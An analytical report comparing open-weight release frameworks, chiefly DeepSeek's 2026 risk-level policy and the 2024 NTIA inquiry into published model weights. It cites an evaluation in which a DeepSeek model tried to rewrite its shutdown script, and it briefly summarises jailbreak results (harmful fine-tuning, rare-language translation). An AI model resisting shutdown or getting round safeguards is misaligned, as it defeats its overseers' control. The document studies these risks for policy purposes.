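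| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No publication unless a red-line analysis confirms a safety margin that DeepSeek has documented internally; the committee must also approve |

Judging each area separately is useful because an average score would hide a worrying ability in one specific task. Exame points out that a system may have such an ability even if it trails the leaders in broad evaluations.

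凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek evaluates what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work. In its red-line analysis, the company then assesses how much risk would remain after all precautions. At L3, the remaining risk has to be below the red line by some margin. If the company finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

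DeepSeek decides how large the margin is. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes the company as basing its red lines mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international discussion. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy has no fixed numerical limits.

DeepSeek's tests without service filters can reveal problems in the downloadable model that tests of the filtered service would understate. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews, it did so 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them.

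Switching off the filters is still a weaker test than OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, because the model keeps its trained refusals. Tse and colleagues want developers to simulate deliberate alteration, including fine-tuning. If DeepSeek does not do this, a model could receive a lower level than its altered copies would.

Closed rivals' scores can cause the opposite error. If DeepSeek tests those models through ordinary accounts, the models will refuse some dangerous tasks and score below their real ability. DeepSeek's own model will then look stronger by comparison and may be placed in L3 when it belongs in L2, though this error at least leads to more caution.

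### The burden of proof and the choice of attacker

Developers can release an L1 model under standard procedures, so DeepSeek needs no special evidence of safety. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, put the burden of proof on the developer. They propose tiers of access based on demonstrated safety, and would allow open release only when credible evidence shows that a model's risks can be effectively reduced. Precedent and commercial pressure would not count as reasons for release. They worry that society may otherwise learn that a model was too dangerous only after people have misused it.

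Özcan and colleagues do not want this rule for every model. They argue that models with very different abilities need different treatment, and in July 2025 some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others. Under their proposal, developers, investors and hosting platforms would build and distribute models, safety institutes and other specialists would set thresholds and assess the risks, and governments would enforce the safeguards.

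The principle of "demonstrated safety" works only if someone sets a standard of evidence for each kind of risk. No test can rule out every danger, so requiring developers to do so would keep every powerful model closed. But the standard should require more than a few reassuring tests.

Any such standard also needs an assumption about who will misuse the model. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out an attack from 1 to 2 percent, and a trained team's from 20 to 60 percent. A developer that reports only the result for novices can call the increase negligible. Zhang wants developers to prevent this by describing the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. He describes attackers by six attributes, from technical skill to available time, each with several tiers drawn from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

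With a shared vocabulary, outsiders could see that two companies had tested for different attackers. Zhang notes that common test methods already contain hidden assumptions about the attacker, so automated questions, misuse attempts by experts and trials with novices can give different pictures of the same model. His taxonomy covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It improves the evidence for a decision, but because he leaves open how much risk is acceptable, a developer still needs one of the other frameworks to decide whether to publish.

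### One model under two schemes

In a hypothetical case, DeepSeek finishes a model that matches the best open-weight models in general ability and in three of the four risk areas, but matches the leading closed models in the fourth, hacking.

DeepSeek would rate the model L2 in those three areas, because matching the strongest open-weight model is enough for L2. It would rate the model L3 in cyberattacks. Inc. Russia reports that an L3 rating in any one area triggers the strictest rule, so that rule would apply to this model despite its L2 ratings elsewhere.

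DeepSeek must now look for a safety margin. Suppose its experts put the red line at a model that can complete half of a set of simulated attacks on defended networks. The new model completes 30 percent without service filters. After a few weeks of further training in hacking, an altered copy completes 45 percent. The margin is 20 percentage points for the original model and 5 for the altered copy. The ethics committee could reasonably accept the larger margin and reject the smaller, so its decision may depend on whether anyone tested an altered copy.

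If the committee says no, DeepSeek can still seek approval to host the model. It can also try to remove some of the model's hacking ability. A cut of about a tenth, like the one Moonshot made to Kimi K3.1 Pro, could put the invented model just below the leading closed models and so move it from L3 to L2. DeepSeek could then publish it without having to show a margin, although it might still be the best hacking model that anyone can download.

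Tse and colleagues' framework would also cover this model, because of its cyber skills. The assessor would start from the altered copy's 45 percent, because enabling capability includes what a well-resourced group could add to the model. After publication, nobody could monitor users or close their accounts. If the model needs expensive hardware, professional teams and rich groups would be the most likely to misuse it at first. Attackers can already use equally skilled closed models, which lowers the marginal risk, but they can't use them as secretly. Finally, the assessor would have to estimate how quickly companies and hospitals could fix the flaws the model finds.

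The model would most likely be rated yellow, because it falls short of the red line but needs precautions. DeepSeek would give it to security teams first and then perhaps open an API. It is unclear whether DeepSeek could publish the weights after that, because Tse and colleagues do not specify a result that would end the restrictions, though Z.ai's example suggests that completed safety evaluations would be enough. At L3, then, DeepSeek keeps the weights unless it finds a margin, whereas a developer in the yellow zone looks for a safe way to widen access.

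Real models, such as GLM-5.3, are harder to classify than the invented one. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on browser flaws, but probably not on long attacks. An assessor using DeepSeek's levels could rate it L3 based on the first result and L2 based on the second. The rating could also depend on whether the comparison includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Excluding such models lowers the standard for "leading closed model", so more models reach L3.

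### Where the schemes agree

| Proposal | What the decision rests on | When the developer may publish weights | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2023 | Typical risks at each level of access | No rule | Nobody in particular |
| Berkeley profile, 2025 | Experience with a more controlled release | After a sufficient period without substantial harm | The developer |
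| Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | Demonstrated safety | When credible evidence shows that the risks can be reduced effectively | Safety institutes and other specialists, with enforcement by governments |
| Zhang, June 2026 | Tests against an attacker described in advance | No rule | The developer |
| Tse and colleagues, November 2026 | An overall judgement of danger and resilience | In the green zone, or possibly after a staged release | The developer, with outside auditors for the strongest models |
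| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 | Ability in four risk areas, compared with rivals | At L1, at L2 with precautions and approval, or at L3 with a safety margin | DeepSeek's ethics committee |

Most importantly, the frameworks agree that publishing weights needs its own justification, because showing that a hosted chatbot is safe does not show that its weights are safe to publish. The recent frameworks also call for more evidence as models become more capable, and they include options between a closed model and an unrestricted download.

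The frameworks disagree about loss of control. DeepSeek assesses it in every model, while Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, but promise to add it if such evidence appears. Concordia AI's finding about the shutdown script is a reason to revisit the question, though a model's behaviour in a test falls short of an AI system escaping control.

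### Levels that fall as rivals advance

DeepSeek's levels depend on other companies' models, so a model can drop to a lower level without any change to its weights. These invented scores for hacking skill show how:

| | January | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Strongest rival open-weight model | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| DeepSeek's unpublished model | 70 | 70 | 70 |
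| Level of DeepSeek's model | L3 | L2 | L1 |

In January, DeepSeek would need a safety margin to publish, but by December it could publish under standard procedures. This change is partly sensible. The marginal risk has fallen, because an attacker who can download a rival model that scores 75 gains little from one that scores 70.

The red-line analysis is the only part of the policy that measures a model against a limit rather than against its rivals, but it applies only at L2 and L3. Suppose the red line is at 68. In January, DeepSeek would have to notice that its model had crossed it. In December, nobody would have to check, because a rival had already published something worse. One careless company could therefore lower the requirements for every developer that used the same policy.

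Relative levels also do little to stop risk from building up over many small releases. DeepSeek would examine each model that sets a new record at L2, but it could approve a long series of them if its experts judged that each fell short of the red line. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. They do not say who should act if several companies have contributed to the trend.

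DeepSeek could correct most of this by running the red-line analysis on any model near a red line, whatever its level. This would take little effort for models that are far behind. It is harder to decide what to do when the analysis finds that an L1 model has crossed the line but adds almost nothing to what people can already download. Refusing to publish it would have little direct effect on attackers, but it would keep one company from treating another's bad decision as permission and leave fewer dangerous models for people to alter or combine.

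### Benefits without numbers

A decision to publish should also depend on what people would gain. Tse and colleagues begin their framework with the benefits of open weights and advise developers to weigh the added benefit against the added risk. But their three zones depend only on risk, so two equally dangerous models fall in the same zone even if one would help millions of patients and the other would help nobody. DeepSeek considers how a model would help defenders, according to ChinaTechNews, but neither company has a method for measuring that help.

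There are almost no good figures for the economic value of open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and another study's estimate that open-source software accounts for about 2.2 percent of national economies in the long run. They acknowledge that research on open-weight models is limited. Even with a reliable total for all such models, a developer would not know the value of one more release.

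For that, benefits need the same subtraction as risks:

marginal benefit = expected benefit with the release − expected benefit without it

Suppose existing open-weight models save their users $300 million a year compared with closed services, and a new release would raise the saving to $310 million. The marginal benefit of the release is $10 million a year. A developer that claims the whole $310 million, while counting only the risk its own model adds, overstates the net benefit of publication by $300 million a year.

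This matters for the invented model with strong cyber skills. It equals its open-weight rivals in most other respects, so a bank or a translator would gain little from it. Most of the marginal benefit of publishing the weights would go to people who defend computer systems, while attackers would account for most of the marginal risk. DeepSeek could give vetted security teams much of the benefit without publishing the weights. That approach would leave out small organisations that nobody has vetted, and victims who need a model on their own machines at once, as Hugging Face did in July. The case for publishing depends largely on how many defenders fall into these groups, which none of the schemes requires the developer to find out.

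Nobody can foresee all the uses of a model, so exact figures for its benefits would be misleading. A developer could still name the main groups that would benefit from publishing the weights, explain why existing models do not serve them, and consider whether a restricted release would serve them. This would be no more speculative than estimating how a future attacker might use the model.

### Who checks the developer

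DeepSeek runs the tests and sets the red lines itself, and it has an interest in the result. Inc. Russia describes openness as one of the company's main advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic. If DeepSeek kept its best models closed, customers who need to run a model on their own hardware could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot. An employee who finds that a model lacks a safety margin would therefore be reporting a result that could lose the company business.

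The policy offers some protection against this pressure. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams evaluating models must be independent of those releasing them. The ethics committee has at least seven members and may include outside experts, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, and the company will review the policy at least once a year. Each new model will come with a statement of the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing.

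But DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. In the invented case, a reader of the statement might learn that a margin exists, but not whether it was 20 points or 5, or whether anyone had tested an altered copy. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was made carefully or for convenience.

Earlier practice gives some reason for doubt. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported in 2025 that the company had tested its models for such risks, at a time when Chinese developers did not publish such results. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing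 grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. All of this came before the new policy, which may change what DeepSeek does.

Western companies have also published weights without explaining how they assessed the risks. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. They add that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation.

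Open weights make it easier to catch a developer's false claim about its model. Once the weights are public, any competent laboratory can repeat the tests, remove the model's refusals and report what it finds. A developer that expects this has a reason to be honest, especially if it wants business customers. But laboratories can do this only after the release, so what they find can improve only the developer's next decision.

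Checks before publication therefore matter more. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, because text answers alone do not show what an altered version could do. Concordia AI already tests Chinese models, but it also co-wrote Z.ai's framework and helped create the red-line categories that DeepSeek refers to, so it has a large part in both writing the standards and testing against them. More independent testers would make the results easier to trust.

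Laws mostly require developers to disclose their methods. Zhang notes that California requires leading developers to share their risk practices, and that governments have generally enforced transparency without prescribing technical measures. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most capable models should also run adversarial tests and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. China's rules have mainly covered public online services within the country. A government that gathered its own evidence on open-weight models, as the NTIA proposed, could compare it with what developers report.

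A developer could make its decisions easier to check without publishing dangerous details. Before testing a model, it could give an outside auditor its description of the attacker, its red line and the smallest margin it would accept. The auditor could later check whether the developer had kept to them. DeepSeek's experts would still choose where to draw the line, but they could no longer move it after seeing the model's score.

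## What did the NTIA ask, and what was it told?

The frameworks of 2026 mostly let developers decide whether to publish a model's weights. In 2024, the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public whether the government should have a say in such decisions.

In section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce, working through the head of the NTIA, to gather views on AI models with published weights from companies, academics and civil society. The Secretary was also to consult the Secretary of State, report to the president on the models' benefits and risks, and recommend policies. The NTIA cannot ban or license AI models. Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) points out that the agency is not a policymaking body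 and that its report would only be advice.

The NTIA did not explain in its request for comments why Biden had chosen it. He probably did so because it already worked on internet policy, where people have argued about open-source software for decades. Its parent department also had some power to act on the advice, because it can restrict exports of software and data that endanger biosecurity, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted in its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

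### Which models the order covered

The order concerns "dual-use foundation models" and defines them by five features:

- They learn from broad data.
- They generally learn by self-supervision, which means from data that people have not labelled.
- They have at least tens of billions of parameters.
- They are useful in a wide range of contexts.
- They perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify them to do so.

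The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. This rule suits open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

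The size clause is the easiest to apply because anyone can look up a model's parameter count, whereas nobody had an agreed test for the last feature. NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), excludes models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from the definition, including the image generators behind much of the best-documented harm.

It also excludes Evo, a model with 7 billion parameters that designs DNA, RNA and proteins. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. But according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, less than a month after the release someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans but are not known to cause disease. The center asked the NTIA to consider biological tools too, because it expected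 them to grow quickly.

Other critics found the official definition too narrow. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) asked NIST, the government's standards agency, to replace "and" with "or" in its definition so that it would cover all models of concern.

### The questions

The NTIA published its Request for Comment on 26 February 2024 under docket number NTIA-2023-0009 and gave the public until 27 March to answer. Kapoor and colleagues counted more than 50 questions. The Federal Register's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) lists them in nine groups:

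| Group | Subject | One of the questions, in short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meaning of "open" and "widely available" | How long after a closed model does a similar open one appear? |
| 2 | Risks | How do they compare with the risks of closed models? |
| 3 | Benefits | What do open weights offer for competition and research? |
| 4 | Other parts of a model | Does publishing these as well change the risks or benefits? |
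| 5 | Technical safeguards | Can anyone regain control of weights after their release? |
| 6 | Law and business | What can the history of open-source software teach? |
| 7 | Governance | Should websites host models that fail safety standards? |
| 8 | Planning for change | Is the computing power used in training a good measure of risk? |
| 9 | Anything else | What other issues matter? |

The NTIA took the order's definition as given. It assumed benefits slightly more readily than risks, asking what the benefits were but "what, if any," the risks were. More importantly, it asked commenters to compare the risks of open weights with those of closed models and other software, which built marginal risk into the inquiry from the start. Anyone who thought a sufficiently dangerous model should stay closed, whatever else was available, had to argue against this framing.

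The main term the NTIA left open was "widely available". It acknowledged that there was no consensus on the meaning and asked whether to define it by a number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million. A number would work badly because nobody can take back weights once they are released. With a threshold of 10,000, a newly posted model would not count as widely available until its 10,000th download, when a restriction would come too late. A single recipient can also share the files publicly, as happened when Meta's first LLaMA model leaked.

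Meta (2024) suggested reserving the term "widely available" for openly released models at the frontier of capability. This mixes up how many people can get a model with how capable it is, so a weak model that anyone can download would not count as widely available. The NTIA eventually chose a simpler test based on whether the weights have been released openly to the public, by download or otherwise.

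### Who answered

The NTIA (2024) received 332 written comments and held two public events. Its announcement gives no breakdown of the comments by position. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* puts the number at 362 and summarises 31, most of them favourable to openness. But the Initiative promotes open source and chose which comments to list, so its selection cannot show what share of commenters held any view.

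The comments were also not independent of each other. Kapoor and colleagues published their paper on marginal risk the day after the request appeared, and Meta and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, both relied on it in their comments. Joelle Pineau of Meta, Miranda Bogen of CDT and Stefano Maffulli, who ran the Open Source Initiative, had co-written the paper. Several comments that make the same argument may therefore be based on the same piece of research.

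### Comments against restrictions

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, compared open weights with encryption and argued that restrictions would slow innovation without reducing the risk. Meta made a similar comparison. The US once limited exports of web browsers with strong encryption, but later dropped many of the limits. The analogy supports the claim that controls fail when people abroad can make the same product. It is a weaker guide to how dangerous open weights are, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model can help someone attack others.

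Mozilla (2024) and CDT organised a joint letter urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models. According to the Open Source Initiative, the research group EleutherAI called restrictions a costly intervention with comparatively little benefit. Microsoft was less categorical, asking the government to consult open-source developers about the effects of any policy and to adjust its policies where risks were concerning.

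CDT (2024) wanted evidence of a particular danger before any broad restriction, and thought nobody had yet adequately shown such a danger from existing or imminent open models. It also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech might limit what the government could do.

In a comment published by Stanford HAI (2024), 21 researchers, including several at Stanford and Princeton, told the NTIA that there was too little evidence for a decisive recommendation on risk. They wanted agencies to assess marginal risk themselves, fund research on it and consider requiring developers to disclose information. But they warned against making developers liable for what others do with their models, because developers of open-weight models cannot easily control this.

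### Comments in favour of regulating uses

Meta wanted any rules to focus on how people use AI. Its example was fraudulent e-mails, which do harm only when someone opens one and hands over a password or installs a malicious program. Better login security protects that person whether or not a model wrote the message. According to the Open Source Initiative, the software company Databricks wanted rules for consumer products and high-risk applications, with the duties falling on whoever deploys the model. Databricks would have allowed open weights even for the most capable models.

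The researchers at Stanford and elsewhere also favoured acting after a model's weights are published, for instance by tracing how people use the model. They suggested this might be the best point to intervene even for sexual images of real people and child abuse material, where they thought the marginal risk was greatest.

Rules on how AI is used work well for a bank or an employer that the authorities can inspect. They do little to stop criminals, whom the authorities usually catch only after they have harmed someone. That delay is tolerable for most fraud, but a pandemic could kill millions before anyone identified the person responsible.

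Meta accepted that someone should weigh the risks before a model is released, and wanted developers to keep deciding what to release. It had given only a small group of researchers access to its voice generator Audiobox, for fear of impersonation, and had withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity.

### Comments in favour of tests and thresholds

OpenAI (2024) proposed that developers test models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more for catastrophic risks before any release, open or closed. For open weights, it said the tests should include ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model, such as fine-tuning. OpenAI ran tests of this kind the following year, before it released gpt-oss.

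OpenAI wanted to exempt cheaper models from testing, since they seemed much less dangerous and it would be a heavy burden on their developers. If a thorough test cost $1 million, it would add a third of one percent to the cost of a $300 million model but double the cost of a $1 million one.

A cost threshold can miss models that are cheap to train but dangerous. Meta objected to the order's computing-power threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, arguing that training keeps getting cheaper and that small fine-tuned models could also be risky. The same objection applies to OpenAI's proposal. Meta's largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters, enough to satisfy the order's size clause. But Seger and colleagues had estimated that it cost at least $1.7 million to train, so it was probably far too cheap for OpenAI's tests.

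OpenAI also said that keeping control of its models had helped it and Microsoft find and stop state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It argued that if those models had been open, the hackers could have run them on their own machines without OpenAI noticing.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the NTIA about AI companies that exaggerate the risks of open models to protect themselves from competition. It was reasonable to suspect OpenAI of this because it sold access to closed models, but its proposal would have applied to those models too. Meta had an equally strong interest in being free to publish model weights.

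Other commenters focused on the worst outcomes. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for narrow rules against models that would substantially help someone recreate a dangerous extinct virus or make a new one that could start a pandemic. It also suggested the government consider whether targeted export controls might be justified in future. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) went further and recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

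The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies how people could lose control of very capable AI. Its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) argued that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or rule out unexpected abilities afterwards, and that publishing the weights makes any mistake about its abilities permanent.

OpenAI and Meta both wanted the same standards to apply to open and closed models. Equal treatment could restrict open models more in practice, as it could under Amodei's 2026 proposal.

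### Disputes about facts

Evidence could settle some of the disagreements, such as whether open models would catch up with closed ones. Meta predicted that open models would match and then exceed them, and pointed out that Llama 2 beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, three years after GPT-3, so the example is just as consistent with a three-year lag. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, thought that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag.

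By late 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by only about three to seven months, though Meta had expected them to overtake closed models.

Commenters also disagreed about how much safer closed models were. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited researchers who had spent $200 on computing to remove Llama 2's safeguards against questions about viruses. CDT cited experiments showing that closed models' safeguards could also be defeated. In one, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 harmful examples largely undid the safeguards of both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. In another, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 percent of the time by translating harmful requests into rarely used languages.

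These findings are compatible, and they show that the safeguards of both open and closed models were weak in 2024. CDT accepted that a closed developer can fix a weakness after discovering it, as Microsoft did when people used its image generator to make fake sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift. It remained unclear how quickly and how often closed developers would do so.

Meta also predicted that if the US restricted open weights, other countries would supply them instead. Chinese companies have since taken the lead in open-weight models, even though the US imposed no such restriction. Leaving American companies free to publish was therefore not enough to keep the US ahead, but Meta's warning could still be right, since a ban might have given Chinese companies the lead sooner.

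### Disputes about the burden of proof

Commenters drew opposite conclusions from the same data, so better data would not have settled everything. For example, OpenAI's biology trial of GPT-4 found no statistically significant improvement over web search alone. OpenAI and the researchers behind the marginal-risk paper took this as reassuring about current models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that experts with GPT-4 had scored higher on all five measures of accuracy.

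If the model made no difference and the measures were independent, each would have an even chance of going up:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/32, or about 3 percent

But the same people produced all five scores. Someone who did well on one measure would tend to do well on the others, so the real probability is higher. The pattern was a reason to run a larger trial, but it did not prove that GPT-4 helped.

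Respondents disagreed less about existing models than the tone of the debate suggests. MIRI thought that existing models probably posed no catastrophic risk, and the center at Johns Hopkins accepted that they did not substantially help people plan biological attacks. OpenAI considered the evidence about future catastrophic risks insufficient to confirm them or rule them out. Respondents mostly disagreed about future models, and about what should happen before anyone had good evidence about them.

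| Commenter | What should happen while the evidence is incomplete | Who should produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Developers may publish | Whoever wants broad restrictions |
| Stanford HAI | Developers may publish | Researchers and government agencies, helped by developers' disclosures |
| Meta | Each developer decides case by case | The developer, using common standards |
| OpenAI | The costliest models wait for tests, and cheaper ones need none | The developer |
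| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | The government prepares narrow rules for dangerous future models | Researchers, but the government should not wait for them |

CDT's position protects harmless models from bans based on speculation, but it could fail badly if the first convincing evidence came from an attack that used published weights. MIRI's argument, by contrast, would leave the developer of a harmless model with no way to prove that the model is safe.

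OpenAI's proposal avoids both extremes by asking for a test that a model can pass or fail. It depends on the quality of the test, and OpenAI admitted that the science of such tests was at an early stage. Commenters with very different views asked the government for help. OpenAI wanted it to bring experts together to develop realistic tests, the researchers at Stanford and elsewhere wanted more money for studies of marginal risk, and the Center for AI Policy wanted better forecasts of when dangerous models might arrive.

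## What did the NTIA conclude, and how sound was its reasoning?

The NTIA's report, published on 30 July 2024, advised the government not to restrict the publication of model weights for now, but to watch for new risks and build the ability to respond to them.

In its press release, the NTIA (2024) described this as "embracing openness". The report is more cautious, finding too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* called it "ultimately inconclusive" on whether restrictions were needed.

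### What counted as marginal

The NTIA treated a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It differs in size between dual-use foundation models with published weights and those without.
- It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, which includes search engines and AI models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from future releases, over and above what people can already do with published models.

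The condition about future releases applies mainly to restrictions, because no rule can recall weights that are already public. The condition makes sense for a single decision, but it lets the baseline rise with every release. The NTIA saw part of this problem and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It did not explain what to do when a dangerous model adds almost nothing to what people can already download.

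The condition about size could leave a dangerous ability uncounted in both small and large models. The NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. If a model as small as Llama 3 8B learned to do something dangerous, the report would not cover it. The same ability in a larger model would no longer count as a marginal risk, because a small model would have it too. The NTIA avoided this problem by not applying its condition strictly. It discussed small image generators at length and advised the government to look at ten features of a model, including its training data, users and tested abilities, instead of relying on size.

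Judging openness by marginal risk was uncontroversial. New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) praised the approach, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a high-level consensus in favour of it.

### The findings

The NTIA thought that published weights might help non-experts develop weapons. But it stated that no existing model, open or closed, offered more help than the internet, and that an attacker would also need materials, equipment and skill. Its claim about existing models was too confident, because the trials available in 2024 could have missed a modest effect. The NTIA expected more danger from future models that reasoned better over many steps or were trained on confidential weapons data.

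In cybersecurity, the NTIA considered deceptive messages the most likely near-term problem. Hackers could already get attack tools for free and might not bother to change their methods. Defenders could adapt open models without sending sensitive data to another company.

The NTIA addressed loss of control only in an endnote. It explained that it could not discuss the risk in any depth because AI agents could not yet carry out complex, open-ended tasks on their own. That was a fair description of the agents of 2024, but evading human control was one of only three dangers the executive order named.

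In its findings on geopolitics, the NTIA assumed that the United States would supply the best open models. It feared that rival countries would use these models for military and intelligence work and get around American limits on chip exports, because they would no longer need to train such models themselves. It also hoped that wide use of American models would spread American norms and strengthen ties with countries such as South Korea, France and Poland. Now that Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, restricting American ones would deny China much less than the NTIA supposed, and the influence the NTIA hoped for may go to China.

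The NTIA's clearest finding of added risk was that open models had increased the marginal risk of child abuse material and of intimate images made without consent, compared with both closed models and older technology. It was less sure about politics. It wrote that open models had added to the risk of deepfakes in elections but might not make the problem substantially worse, because closed models could produce deepfakes too. It found that experts were divided on disinformation.

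The finding on sexual images fits awkwardly with the conclusion that there was too little evidence for restrictions. The NTIA correctly noted that restrictions on dual-use foundation models would miss the small models behind these images, but that is as much a reason to change the size limit as to avoid restrictions.

The NTIA expected open weights to help companies that build products on existing models, but not to change who can train the leading ones. Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the funding requested for a planned national computing programme for researchers was $2.6 billion over six years. The NTIA warned that a market with many products built on a few companies' models could look more competitive than it was. It also expected research to benefit, but thought this would depend on access to computing power and training data.

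The NTIA considered the distant future too uncertain to forecast. Openness lets more people try new things with a model, so it tends to increase both good and bad uses. Laboratory tests cannot predict which uses people will think of. The NTIA therefore declined to judge whether open models did more good or harm overall.

### Three options

The NTIA compared three policies:

| Policy | What it could include | For | Against |
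|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict weights | Bans, export controls, licences, compulsory staged release | Makes misuse harder for criminals and rival states | Slows safety research, drives talent and investment abroad, may violate free speech, and fails if other countries keep publishing |
| Monitor and prepare to act | Testing, audits, disclosure, government expertise | Keeps the benefits, allows targeted responses, and gives the government time to learn | Costs the government and companies money, may expose trade secrets, and may achieve little if done badly |
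| Accept or promote openness | No new rules, or subsidies and favourable purchasing rules | Places the least burden on developers and helps research and small businesses | Leaves the government less able to understand or reduce the risks, and may make them worse |

*Doomsday Isn’t Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, a From the New World commentary in favour of open models, remarked that the NTIA listed three approaches and picked the middle one "in classic agency report style". The NTIA also drew on the other two, recommending subsidies for open models and keeping restrictions available for later.

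The NTIA's comparison is weakest on narrow rules. OpenAI had proposed requiring the most expensive models to pass safety tests before release. The NTIA acknowledged that targeted restrictions might have fewer drawbacks than broad ones, but it did not assess such a requirement separately. Its main objections, such as lost research and departing talent, are much weaker against a testing requirement for a handful of models than against a general ban.

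### Collect, evaluate, act

The first step in the NTIA's plan was to gather evidence. The agency wanted the government to standardise audits and encourage developers to disclose information, and to require audits and disclosure where appropriate. The audits would cover closed models too, because their abilities were a good guide to what open models would soon be able to do. The NTIA also suggested giving independent researchers access to some closed models, funding outside research, and using the Department of Energy's supercomputers to study the risks.

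The NTIA also asked the government to set criteria for which models "should undergo pre-release testing". This may be the most important measure in the plan, because it is the only one that could reveal a danger while the developer can still keep the weights private. But the NTIA did not say whether developers would have to have their models tested, or wait for the results before publishing the weights.

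For each risk, including unlikely ones, the government would keep a file listing early-warning indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses once an indicator reaches its threshold. An indicator could be technical, such as an agent's ability to act outside its own computer, or social, such as how many people use a system.

To evaluate the evidence, the government would track the capability lag, which the NTIA called the "policymaking runway". A restriction works best before an ability appears in an open model, so the lag limits how long the government can take to decide. The NTIA collected commenters' estimates of the lag in a footnote, and they varied widely. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI calculated that Llama 2 had taken about eight months to rival GPT-3.5. Meta and Hugging Face declined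 to give a general figure.

Judging all this would require scientists, lawyers, social scientists and policy analysts. The NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, and made hiring such experts central to its advice.

The government would consider acting once a risk passed its threshold and the marginal risks came to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. It could then forbid a model's release altogether, allow only a hosted version, limit access to chosen users or require websites to remove the weights. The NTIA thought that existing export law might provide some of these powers and that Congress could provide others, but it did not examine the legal questions in detail. It also stressed that restrictions would depend heavily on cooperation with other countries.

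The NTIA often preferred measures other than restricting model weights. If a model helps people make a dangerous object, the government can control the materials. Better e-mail filters can stop fraudulent messages. These measures still work after a model's release. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists similar measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping offline backups, finds little concrete evidence of how well they work against dangers from AI.

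### The monitoring template

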